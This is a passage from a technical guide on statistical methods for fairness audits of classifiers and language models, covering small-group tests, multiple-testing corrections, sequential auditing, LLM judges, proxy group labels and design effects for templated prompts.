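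Merging small groups takes even less effort and has the same weakness. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), auditors tend to drop groups that are too small or merge them into a catch-all such as "other", whose members may have little in common. The 2024 audit by Zambrano and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues discuss, had four Native American students and 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, against 831 white students. Merging the two smaller groups would give 18 students, still far too few, and the result wouldn't describe either group.

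### The privacy objection

Choi and colleagues point out that collecting more data from marginalized groups can subject them to closer surveillance and give them less control over their information. Some of these groups also distrust institutions for good historical reasons, such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most of the harm would fall on the people the audit is supposed to protect. The objection applies especially to oversampling, because it raises the number of minority cases.

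When auditors can't get more data, Choi and colleagues recommend resampling the existing cases with the bootstrap and reporting a confidence interval. This is sensible for moderately small groups but doesn't work for the tiny groups in their simulation. If a group of 10 has one positive, about 35% of resamples contain no positive, and their AUC is undefined. If the auditor resamples positives and negatives separately, the same positive appears every time, so the confidence interval doesn't reflect any uncertainty in its score.

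*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) audits a model that predicts high income from US census data. It compares the share of each group that gets a favourable prediction with the share among everyone else. One group, girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other", had two members in the test set. The 95% bootstrap interval for the gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. Both people had the same prediction, so every resample gave the same rate for the group.

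### Borrowing from other groups

Another remedy is to estimate all the groups together and let the small ones borrow information from the rest. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is a weighted average:

estimate = w × group's own AUC + (1 − w) × average AUC

w = (variance of true AUCs between groups) / (variance between groups + sampling variance of this group's AUC)

Suppose true AUCs vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.04. The AUC of the college's minority has a standard error of about 0.061, so the weight on its observed AUC is w = 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0037), or about 0.3. If the observed AUCs are 0.70 for the minority and 0.80 on average, the estimate for the minority is 0.77.

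Official statisticians have long used such methods, which they call small area estimation. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) applies a version to large educational assessments, where rules against publishing results for small groups hide those groups from policy debates. The amount of borrowing varies between groups, depending on the data. *A structured regression approach* applies the idea to audits of AI systems and reports that, for groups with fewer than 25 observations, its estimates are reliable and considerably more accurate than estimates from analysing each group alone.

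That accuracy is an average over groups. Borrowing assumes that a small group is probably similar to the others, so if the model fails one small group badly, the estimate for that group will be too favourable. In the example, a true AUC of 0.70 would be estimated as 0.77 on average. Borrowing therefore gives a reasonable picture of many groups at once but is poorly suited to ruling out serious harm to one of them. Singh and colleagues leave open how many cases an audit needs when it borrows information across groups, and there is no standard formula for this.

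### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara and colleagues propose one procedure for groups of every size. For the gap in favourable predictions it works like this:

1. Count four kinds of people: those in the group with favourable and with unfavourable predictions, and the same for everyone else.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, divide the gap by its standard error and use the normal distribution, as in an ordinary test.
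3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian calculation. Start from a prior that treats all possible rates as equally likely, update it with the counts, and draw many plausible pairs of rates from the result.
4. Take the middle 95% of the gaps between those pairs, and declare a disparity if this interval excludes zero.

The same method works for a gap in true positive rates, using only the people who are truly positive. Suppose the college's model flags 13 of its 20 minority dropouts and 144 of its 180 majority dropouts, or 65% against 80%. It missed only 7 minority dropouts, so the Bayesian branch applies. The interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.03, so the audit can't exclude a gap of zero, even though the observed gap looks serious.

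The ordinary test fails in small groups because it estimates the variance from the observed rate. If a group's rate is 0% or 100%, the estimated variance is zero, as if the rate were known exactly. Over 20 random splits of the census data, the procedure flagged 1,159 disparities with a cut-off of 1 instead of 30. With any cut-off from 10 to 1,000, it flagged between 1,096 and 1,098, so 30 is a cautious choice, and changing it within that range barely changes the count.

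For the two girls, the Bayesian interval runs from −0.190 to 0.488, which fairly reflects how little evidence two people provide. But in groups this small, the prior largely determines the interval. With a strong prior built from the training data, it runs only from −0.195 to 0.000. For a group of 1,522, the choice of prior moves the limits by less than 0.02. Ferrara and colleagues describe the Bayesian intervals as calibrated for any sample size. That calibration holds on average over the prior distribution of rates, so it doesn't guarantee a 5% false positive rate for every fair model.

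The procedure also covers fewer measures than the permutation test. It handles only those calculated from counts of right and wrong predictions, so it can test a rate gap at the tutoring threshold but not an AUC difference or ABROCA.

### Groups too small to settle

Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. If a model gives unfavourable predictions to half of all people, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group of 10 needs at least 9 unfavourable predictions to show a disadvantage. If 90% of all people get unfavourable predictions, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, because even 35 in a row would happen by chance 2.5% of the time.

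Even in groups above the minimum size, power rises slowly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used artificial data with a known gap, in which the model found 85% of positives in a large reference group and 70% in each small group. With 5 positives in the small group, the test found the gap statistically significant in about 9% of runs. With 30 positives it did so in 52%, and with 120 in 95%. With the college's 20 minority dropouts, the test would miss a gap of 15 percentage points at least about half the time.

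Intersectional groups, such as women over 50 who are foreign workers, reach this limit quickly. The same study held out half of a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants for testing and audited about 31 overlapping groups defined by sex, age and foreign-worker status. It certified an average of 0.3 gaps there, compared with 27 of 35 on the COMPAS data, which had about 2,500 test cases. The German groups had only about 11 positives each, so the near-absence of certified gaps is very weak evidence about whether that model is fair.

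*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends labelling an uncertified group "unresolved" and publishing its size, raw gap, interval and minimum detectable gap. This is much better than reporting "no significant bias". If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, the paper advises looking at other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses, how group membership could affect them, and what staff do with the output. For example, if the college's model relies on school grades and refugee students often arrive without any, the college can identify a likely problem before it has data on 120 refugee dropouts.

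The paper's main contribution is a training method that corrects a gap only to the extent that the data support it. The method avoids fitting the model to noise, and on the artificial data it reduced the gaps in well-measured groups. But it also leaves real gaps in small groups uncorrected, a limitation noted in the paper.

### Correcting for many tests

Testing every group separately makes a false alarm more likely, even when each test is sound. If a fair model goes through 44 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 90%. The number of tests is groups times measures times models, so it grows fast.

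The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 44 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/44 = 0.0011 to count as significant. This limits the chance of one or more false alarms to 5%, regardless of how the tests are related. It also makes real gaps harder to find, so keeping 80% power for each test takes about 2.1 times as many cases as it would without the correction.

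The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the gaps declared. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with k × 0.05/(number of tests). The auditor then finds the last position that passes and rejects everything up to it. For five groups it might look like this:

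| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.210 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Benjamini–Hochberg declares three gaps and Bonferroni one. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence between them.

The choice between Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on what follows a significant result. If the college will look more closely at each flagged group, a few false alarms do little harm and Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice. If one significant result means withdrawing the model, Bonferroni is safer.

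Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, audited COMPAS on 6,781 people in 58 groups formed from race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the overall rate. Because they considered a false flag less harmful than wrongly clearing a group, they limited only the false discovery rate, to 10%.

To clear a group, Cherian and Candès want bounds that hold for all groups at once. They resample the data many times, record the largest estimation error across all groups in each resample, and use the 95th percentile of those errors to set every group's margin. Overlapping groups tend to have similar errors, so the margin can be smaller than Bonferroni's. Small groups have such large errors that they would set the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the errors by group size, and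 below a chosen minimum size they stop estimating a group's own variance. The smallest groups still get very wide bounds, which no method can avoid.

### When the shuffles run out

A permutation test with 200 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/201 = 0.00498. A Bonferroni correction for 44 tests requires a p-value of about 0.0011 or lower, so no subgroup difference can reach significance, even if the model is useless for one group.

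Benjamini–Hochberg has a similar problem. These are its first few limits for 44 tests:

| Position | Limit | Can a p-value of 0.00498 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | no |
| 2 | 0.0023 | no |
| 3 | 0.0034 | no |
| 4 | 0.0045 | no |
| 5 | 0.0057 | yes |

The procedure can therefore reject nothing or at least five hypotheses, but never one to four. If a model has an enormous gap for one group and none for the others, the audit will almost certainly report no significant gaps. (The five don't all have to be at the floor in every case. Nine p-values of 2/201 would also pass, because the ninth limit is 0.0102.)

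The 44-test audit by Dang and colleagues used 200 shuffles and could detect gaps only because at least six of its tests reached the smallest possible p-value, 1/201. To detect a single gap among 44 tests, 1/(shuffles + 1) must be at most 0.05/44, which requires at least 879 shuffles. An auditor generally needs at least 20 times as many shuffles as tests, and several times more than that to estimate the smallest p-values precisely.

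### Auditing the same model repeatedly

If a college audits a model every year by testing a new class of students at the 5% level, a fair model has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten years. Adding each new class to the old data and retesting the total lowers that chance to about 19% after ten classes of equal size, because the tests share data. But the chance of a false alarm still approaches 100% as the college continues testing.

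For a fixed number of audits, the simplest approach is to divide the 5% between them, for example 1% for each of five annual audits. Sequential tests are more flexible. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents one for an outside auditor who pays for every query. After each case, the auditor compares the best-fitting explanation in which the gap is above the tolerance with the best-fitting one in which it is within the tolerance. The audit stops when one fits the data much better than the other, or when the query budget runs out.

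In the experiments, audits of models with gaps close to the tolerance were often inconclusive. That seems right, since telling a gap of 0.049 from one of 0.051 would take millions of cases. Audits of true positive rates also needed many more queries than audits of favourable predictions, because only the positive cases count. The stopping boundaries are rules of thumb with no exact guarantee on error rates, so an auditor should check them by simulation first.

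Methods based on e-values do guarantee a limit on false alarms, even with repeated checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes them as testing by betting. Suppose the college starts with an imaginary $1 and goes through its dropouts in pairs, one low-income student and one other. The money grows by 30% if the model misses only the low-income student, shrinks by 30% if it misses only the other student, and otherwise stays the same. If the model is equally good at finding both kinds of dropout, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The college can therefore check after every pair and declare a gap as soon as it has $20.

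If the model really finds 60% of low-income dropouts and 80% of other dropouts, the betting test needs roughly 75 pairs on average to detect the gap. An auditor who knew the size of the gap in advance would usually do better with a single test of fixed sample size. But betting lets the auditor stop early when the gap is large and continue when it is small, without deciding in advance how many times to check the results.

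*KAISEN* tested an alarm for continuous monitoring that adds up deviations in the gap over time and goes off when the total crosses a threshold. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which simulated group of patients the alarm monitored than on which disease the model predicted. A threshold tuned on one group didn't carry over to another, so a college shouldn't borrow its alarm settings from elsewhere.

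## Setting up the test for a frontier language model

An auditor can compare ROC curves for a language model only when the model acts as a classifier and someone knows the right answer for each case. A model that predicts student dropout comes with scores, outcomes and student records. For a language model, the auditor often has to derive a score from the model's text, assign each case to a group and label the right answer. Mistakes in any of these steps can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one.

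### Tasks with a right answer

Suppose the college uses a language model to grade placement essays from 1 to 6, and students whose essays deserve at least a 4 can skip a writing course. If teachers have graded the same essays, the auditor can label an essay positive when the teachers gave it at least a 4, and use the model's grade as the score. The earlier tests then apply. The same setup works for screening job applications, although an employer usually learns how well applicants do the job only if it hires them.

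Flagging harmful text also has right answers if people have labelled the text. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assembled 46,781 labelled English texts and tested whether language models could tell which ones were biased against a demographic group. The prompted models returned labels without scores, so the comparison used error rates instead of ROC curves. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's false negative rates differed by about 0.6 between the best- and worst-detected of nine categories, such as religion and disability. With examples, the gap was about 0.26. Chance inflates the largest gap among nine categories, much as it inflates ABROCA, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.6 in a test set of this size.

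Other questions, such as how warm a reply should be or whether the model should refuse an open question, have no right answer. For these, the auditor can compare only means or rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) compares a model's answers to 186 questions about the 2024 US election with and without a statement such as "I am a Democrat" in the prompt. It measures how similar in meaning the two answers are, on average. This can show that the model treats people differently, but not which answer is better.

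Refusal rates and other rates that don't depend on a correct answer need fewer cases, because every case is used in the calculation. Detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 15% takes about 1,370 prompts, split into two equal groups. Detecting the same gap in false positive rates takes about 1,950 students at a base rate of 30%, because only the 70% who are actual negatives are used.

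### Turning text into a score

A yes-or-no answer gives only one point on a ROC curve between its two ends, so the auditor needs a finer score. One source is the probability that the model calculates for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The auditor can ask whether an essay deserves a 4 or higher, then divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This takes only one query per essay. But some providers don't reveal these probabilities, and when a model reasons in writing first, the reasoning usually determines its answer, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1.

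The auditor can also ask the same question many times and use the share of positive answers. Ten runs give 11 possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For an essay that the model passes half the time, that share has a standard error of 0.16, so the score is noisy as well as coarse. (Repeated runs on one essay don't count as extra essays.)

The simplest source is a rating that the model gives on request, but ratings create ties. Here are the ten students from the first ROC curve again, with each score converted to a rating from 1 to 5:

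| Rating | Dropouts | Stayers | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The curve now has five points instead of ten, joined by straight lines. Of the 25 dropout-stayer pairs, 19 are in the right order and three are tied. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC is 20.5/25 = 0.82 instead of 0.80.

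A wider scale helps only if the model spreads its grades across it. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had models grade essays from 1 to 6. With a short prompt, the grades from Llama 3.1 70B had a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 1.01 for human grades. If Llama's grades were roughly normally distributed, about nine in ten essays got one of three adjacent grades.

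It also helps to check which values the model returns. Kucia and colleagues asked the model for whole grades and report that it matched the human grade on 17.4% of essays, with an average error of 0.73. If all the grades were whole numbers, the other 82.6% would each be off by at least 1, and the average error would be at least 0.83, so the model probably returned some fractional grades.

Coarse scores cause a more serious problem when the model is stricter with one group. Suppose the underlying scores are normal, with an AUC of 0.80 in both groups. With fine scores, marking every essay in one group down by the same amount would leave both ROC curves unchanged. But if the model only answers yes or no, the AUC is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. If the model's cutoff is halfway between the mean scores of the positives and negatives in group A, A's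 AUC is 0.72. If it passes only 5% of the negatives in group B, B's AUC is 0.64. The difference, about 0.09 before rounding, comes entirely from strictness, because the underlying scores separate good essays from bad ones equally well in both groups. A scale with several grades reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

A permutation test still works with coarse ratings, but many shuffles will produce exactly the same gap as the real labels. Leaving those shuffles out of the p-value, as Borchers does, therefore changes it more than it would with fine scores.

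### Three meanings of "group"

In an audit of a language model, the auditor can assign each text to the group of the person it describes, the person who wrote it, or a fictional person whose name or dialect the auditor put into the prompt. Each choice measures something different. In Majumdar and colleagues' data, posts are grouped by whom they target. In one post, labelled unbiased, the writer complains that people assume every Black person is a criminal. If a filter wrongly removes this post, the audit records an error on a text about race. The audit can't show whether the filter removes more posts by Black writers, because the data don't include who wrote them.

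*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn makes a similar distinction in audits of its ranking systems. Some tests compare the people being ranked, such as job candidates, while others check whether some groups of people who use the rankings, such as recruiters, get worse results.

Auditors often add the detail that signals a person's group, such as a name, themselves, because this is easy and keeps everything else the same. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, invented 518 patients, with details such as gender, race and medical history, and generated questions that they might ask a medical chatbot. If the college swaps only the name on an essay and the grade changes, the cause must be either the name or random variation between runs. An audit of real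 students' essays can't isolate the effect of the name, because the essays differ in many other ways.

But swapping names tests only whether the model responds to names. A model could ignore names and still grade second-language writers less accurately, for example because it lets their grammar affect how it scores their arguments. Swapping names on essays by native speakers would not reveal this, so the college also needs essays written by second-language students. Swapping also assumes that the right answer stays the same, which may be false when the swap changes a patient's sex or age in a medical question. The swapped versions of an essay form pairs, which need their own analysis.

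### When the auditor has to guess the group

Real cases often come without group labels. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members, for example, have reported their race.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and the auditor puts 20% of each into the other group by mistake. The measured rate for A is then 80% of A's true rate plus 20% of B's, and the measured rate for B is the reverse:

measured gap = (0.8A + 0.2B) − (0.2A + 0.8B) = 0.6 × (A − B)

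Actual false positive rates of 10% and 15% become 11% and 14%, so the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of about 1/0.6² = 2.8, from 1,950 cases to about 5,400. The AUC difference also shrinks to 60% of its actual size if the base rates are equal.

The effect is worse when one group is a minority. If group B has 10% of the cases and the auditor again mislabels 20% of each group, most of the people labelled B really belong to A. The measured gap is then only 28% of the true one, and the audit needs about six times as many cases.

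These figures assume that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this assumption on 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race on file. They guessed each voter's race from name and address and compared car insurance prices. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were about $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If mislabelling were unrelated to price, it would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the gap by guessed race was $3.42. Both prices and the chance of guessing race correctly vary by postal area in these data.

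Of the people the method labelled Black, 73.9% were Black. Xin and colleagues describe this figure as the accuracy of the guesses for Black voters, but the method correctly labelled only 65% of the voters who were Black and labelled 32% of them white.

Instead of assigning each person to one group, the auditor can weight everyone by their probability of belonging to it:

weighted false negative rate for A = (sum of A-probabilities of missed positives) / (sum of A-probabilities of all positives)

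For example, if the positives have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of belonging to A and the model misses only the second, the rate is 0.6/1.6 = 38%. Weighting is often better than guessing, but it isn't always. Suppose everyone has either an 80% or a 20% chance of belonging to A, and these probabilities are correct. The measured gap, as a share of the true one, then depends on what drives the model's errors:

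| The model's errors depend on | Assign to the likelier group | Weight by probability |
|---|---|---|
| true group only | 60% | 36% |
| name and address only | 167% | 100% |

The insurance prices resemble the second row. So would an audit that guessed students' first language from the same essays that the model grades.

An auditor who doesn't know which row applies can report a range. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, show how to do this for error rates. For the false negative rate, the auditor assumes a range for the average error in the group probabilities among the positives that the model missed, and another for those it found. The auditor then corrects the rate for every combination of the two errors, adds sampling error with the bootstrap, and reports the widest range. In their audit of a model for osteoporosis, some racial gaps in the false positive rate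 remained even under large assumed errors, as long as those errors were unrelated to the model's own. When they assumed errors of 20% that were perfectly correlated with the model's, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. Collecting more data reduces the sampling error but not the bias from errors in the group probabilities. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) addresses a similar problem, assuming that the auditor knows only the error rate of each guessed label.

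LinkedIn uses weighting in its live audits, with probabilities estimated from surnames, postal areas and the available self-reports. It encrypts them and reveals only group totals. The method's "false positive rate", as Osoba and colleagues define it, divides by everyone in the group instead of only the negatives, so unequal base rates can create a gap between groups. They also count a disparity as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally large groups, this rule needs about two thirds more cases than testing the difference directly, though some strictness is reasonable when comparing six groups. LinkedIn has designed an AUC version of the audit but hasn't deployed it.

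### Essay scoring as a worked case

Kucia and colleagues tested five open-weight models, all versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, on about 40,000 essays from three datasets. One dataset has a single overall grade per essay, and the other two have separate grades for qualities such as grammar and organization. The models graded every essay twice, once with a short prompt that named the qualities and once with the full grading guidelines. These models are well behind today's best, so the study's design is more useful now than its scores.

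The study measured directional bias, which is the average of the model's grade minus the human grade. To find how many essays it takes to detect this bias, Kucia and colleagues started with five essays and calculated a 95% bootstrap interval for the mean error. If the interval included zero, they added five more essays and tried again. They did this for 200 combinations of model, prompt, quality and part of the dataset, and found a bias in 198. Here are some results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the minimum number of essays for each dataset's two parts:

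| Grade | Prompt | Mean error | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, English learners | short | −1.04 | 5 and 5 |
| Overall, US school students | short | −0.39 | 20 and 20 |
| Cohesion, English learners | short | −0.12 | 70 and 85 |
| Overall, US school students | full | −0.05 | 515 and 1,460 |

A handful of essays is enough to show that the model marked grammar about a full point too low on a scale of 1 to 5. The change from −0.39 to −0.05 on the same essays also shows that the college has to audit the prompt as well as the model. It should settle the prompt's wording before the audit and repeat the audit if the wording changes.

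The smallest numbers are too low to use as sample sizes. If a fair model is equally likely to grade too high or too low, five errors will all have the same sign about 6% of the time, and the bootstrap interval will then exclude zero. Checking again after every five essays adds chances of a false alarm. Arawjo (2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, because most of them were too narrow in simulations.

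The rule also gives the size at which one particular sample happened to reach significance, which isn't the size needed for 80% power. For the overall grade with full guidelines, the reported figures imply that individual errors have a standard deviation of about 0.86. Detecting a mean error of 0.05 with 80% power would take roughly (2.80 × 0.86/0.05)² ≈ 2,300 essays.

An estimate of directional bias, however precise, doesn't measure the gap between groups. The study compares the model with human graders and doesn't split the essays by who wrote them. If a model marks every student down by one point, it has a large directional bias but creates no gap. The bias can also average out to zero while a gap remains, as when a model marks one group up by 0.25 points and another group of the same size down by 0.25, which creates a gap of 0.5. Kucia and colleagues sensibly recommend estimating the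 average error and correcting the grades for it, but if the college adds the same correction to every grade, any gap between groups stays unchanged.

A gap between groups also takes more essays to detect than an overall bias of the same size. With the same spread of errors, detecting an overall bias of 0.1 takes about 580 essays. Detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 2,300 if the two groups are equal in size, and about 6,400 if one group wrote only 10% of the essays.

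### Judges that disagree

This setup treats the human grade as correct, so if teachers mark one group's essays unfairly and the model copies them, the audit won't detect the bias. Human labels are also expensive, so auditors increasingly use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to decide the right answer or classify the replies.

Liu and colleagues used three small open models to judge a chatbot's medical answers, for example on whether an answer included advice to see a doctor. The judges' average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.118, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement can be misleading. Two of the judges agreed on 97.6% of answers about whether the chatbot had suggested tests or specialists, but their kappa was 0.000 because they labeled almost every answer "no".

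The choice of judge also changed the conclusions. On the same set of answers, patients who wrote with few details were told to see a doctor significantly more often than patients who wrote carefully according to one judge, and significantly less often according to another. The treatment advice showed no significant gap by gender or race with any judge, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment because the judges were so inconsistent.

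Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges, which exposes disagreement but doesn't remove errors that the judges share. Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays by English learners on four topics, which trained human raters had scored about equally (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six LLM judges, whose agreement with the human scores was substantial by the usual standard (kappa = 0.66 in a sample of 30 essays per topic). The judges' scores still differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), mainly because the judges were too generous on one topic and slightly too harsh on another. Shared errors like these would have the same effect on a comparison between groups of students.

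High agreement can even make false positives more likely. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, which makes a small systematic error easier to detect.

Judge errors can also distort an ROC comparison. Suppose a fair model has an AUC of 0.80 in both groups and half of each group's cases are positive. If the judge labels group A perfectly but gets 10% of group B's labels wrong at random, B's measured AUC falls to 0.74. A larger audit would make this false gap more likely to reach statistical significance.

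### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge labels. For a group's average, the basic version is

corrected average = judge's average on all cases + (human average − judge's average on the human-labelled cases)

Suppose an LLM judge scores 1,000 essays from each of two groups, and teachers also grade 30 random essays from each:

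| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all 1,000 essays | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Judge's average, 30 essays | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Teachers' average, same 30 essays | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Corrected average | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The judge's scores alone show a gap of 0.2, but the judge is too harsh on group A, and correcting for this removes the gap. The auditor has to estimate the correction separately for each group, because a shared correction would leave the false gap in place. The standard error must also include the uncertainty from having only 30 human grades. When Arawjo applied such a correction to the essay topics, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

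The method needs a random sample of cases for the human labels, and the auditor can't use those same cases to improve the judge's prompt. Its benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between judge and human labels:

effective human labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels/all cases))

| ρ² | Effective labels from 30 human labels and 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 72 |
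| 0.9 | 236 |

A good judge reduces the number of human labels an audit needs but doesn't come close to replacing them. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels per group, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Following this recommendation makes the test valid but doesn't give it much power. With 30 human labels per group, a ρ² of 0.4 and grades with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum detectable gap is still about 0.57 of a grade.

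These corrections are most developed for averages and rates. Arawjo knows of an extension to AUC, but it doesn't include a hypothesis test. Having people label every case is still safer for comparing ROC curves.

An audit with many comparisons can get more precision from the same human labels. Emmenegger and colleagues made 72 comparisons, across three models and pairs of prompts that differed in the user's stated race or party. People rated 40 pairs of answers in each comparison, five times per pair, for 14,400 ratings in total. For each comparison, Emmenegger and colleagues used the other 71 to estimate how the judge's scores translate into human ratings, then corrected the result with that comparison's own 40 pairs, which narrowed the confidence intervals. They left out a common refinement, which uses the human labels to decide how much weight to give the judge's scores, because it made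 the intervals too narrow at these sample sizes in a simulated version of the study. Arawjo keeps the refinement but adjusts it for small samples.

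## Prompts that are not independent

The sample-size formulas assume that cases are independent. In an audit of a language model, many cases share a source, such as a template (a prompt in which the auditor changes only a name or a detail), and the model tends to respond to them in the same way. As a result, 2,000 prompts can carry as little information as 150 independent ones. But if every template appears in both groups, sharing templates can make the audit more precise.

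### Where the dependence comes from

Suppose the college also runs a chatbot that answers students' questions, and an auditor wants to know whether it refuses one group more often than another. The auditor writes 40 templates, such as "I missed the deadline in [course]. Can I still hand in my essay?", and makes 50 prompts from each. If the chatbot tends to refuse questions about deadlines, it will refuse many of the 50 prompts from this template, and the auditor will learn little from the last 40 prompts.

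Repeated runs of one prompt usually produce similar results. Grading errors on texts by the same author are also related, because a model that misjudges a student's style will probably misgrade all of that student's essays. When several models answer the same questions, they often refuse the same ones.

An auditor can also create dependence by accident. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The usual verdict differed between the two set-ups in about 15% of comparisons, and five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. If the college grades one group's essays in one long conversation and the other group's in another, the effect of earlier grades could look like a gap between the groups. Starting a new conversation for every essay avoids the problem.

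### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a set of observations that share a source. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are:

intraclass correlation = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

For example, the chatbot might refuse 25% of the prompts from half of the templates and 75% from the other half. Overall it refuses 50%, and a yes-or-no outcome with that rate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each template's rate is 0.25 above or below the average, so the variance between templates is 0.25² = 0.0625. The intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template, is 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25.

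To see what this does to an average, take a cluster of m outcomes, each with variance σ², where any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of the m variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent outcomes would give mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, and because different clusters are independent of one another, it also applies to the average over all of them:

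design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

effective sample size = number of observations / design effect

With 50 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25. This applies when each template belongs to one group, for example because international students ask about visas and home students about state grants. The 2,000 prompts then carry as much information as 2,000/13.25 = 151 independent ones. An auditor who ignores the templates will use a standard error √13.25 = 3.6 times too small, and a 5% test will find a "significant" gap in about 59% of audits of a fair chatbot.

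Making more prompts from the same templates hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation between prompts from the same template. With 40 templates and a correlation of 0.25, that limit is 40/0.25 = 160.

Detecting refusal rates of 10% and 15% takes about 1,370 independent prompts. With a correlation of 0.25 and each template in one group, the requirement becomes:

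| Prompts per template | Design effect | Prompts needed | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2,740 | 548 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 4,450 | 445 |
| 50 | 13.25 | 18,150 | 363 |

Five prompts per template is a reasonable compromise here. Going from 5 to 50 reduces the number of templates needed by only a third and takes almost seven times as many prompts in total.

The formula assumes clusters of equal size. If half of the 40 templates supply 10 prompts each and the other half supply 90 each, the average cluster size is still 50, but the design effect is about 21 because the large clusters contain most of the prompts. The auditor can allow for this by replacing m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of prompts, which is 82 here.

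*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to safety benchmarks, whose prompts also come from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample size is 71% smaller than the number of prompts. The paper describes putting this effective sample size into a formula for independent yes-or-no outcomes as a "first-order heuristic". Its preferred method is a model in which each prompt family has its own underlying rate.

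### Correlations that researchers have measured

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how large these correlations are. None of them compares ROC curves between demographic groups, so their values are only a starting point for planning an audit.

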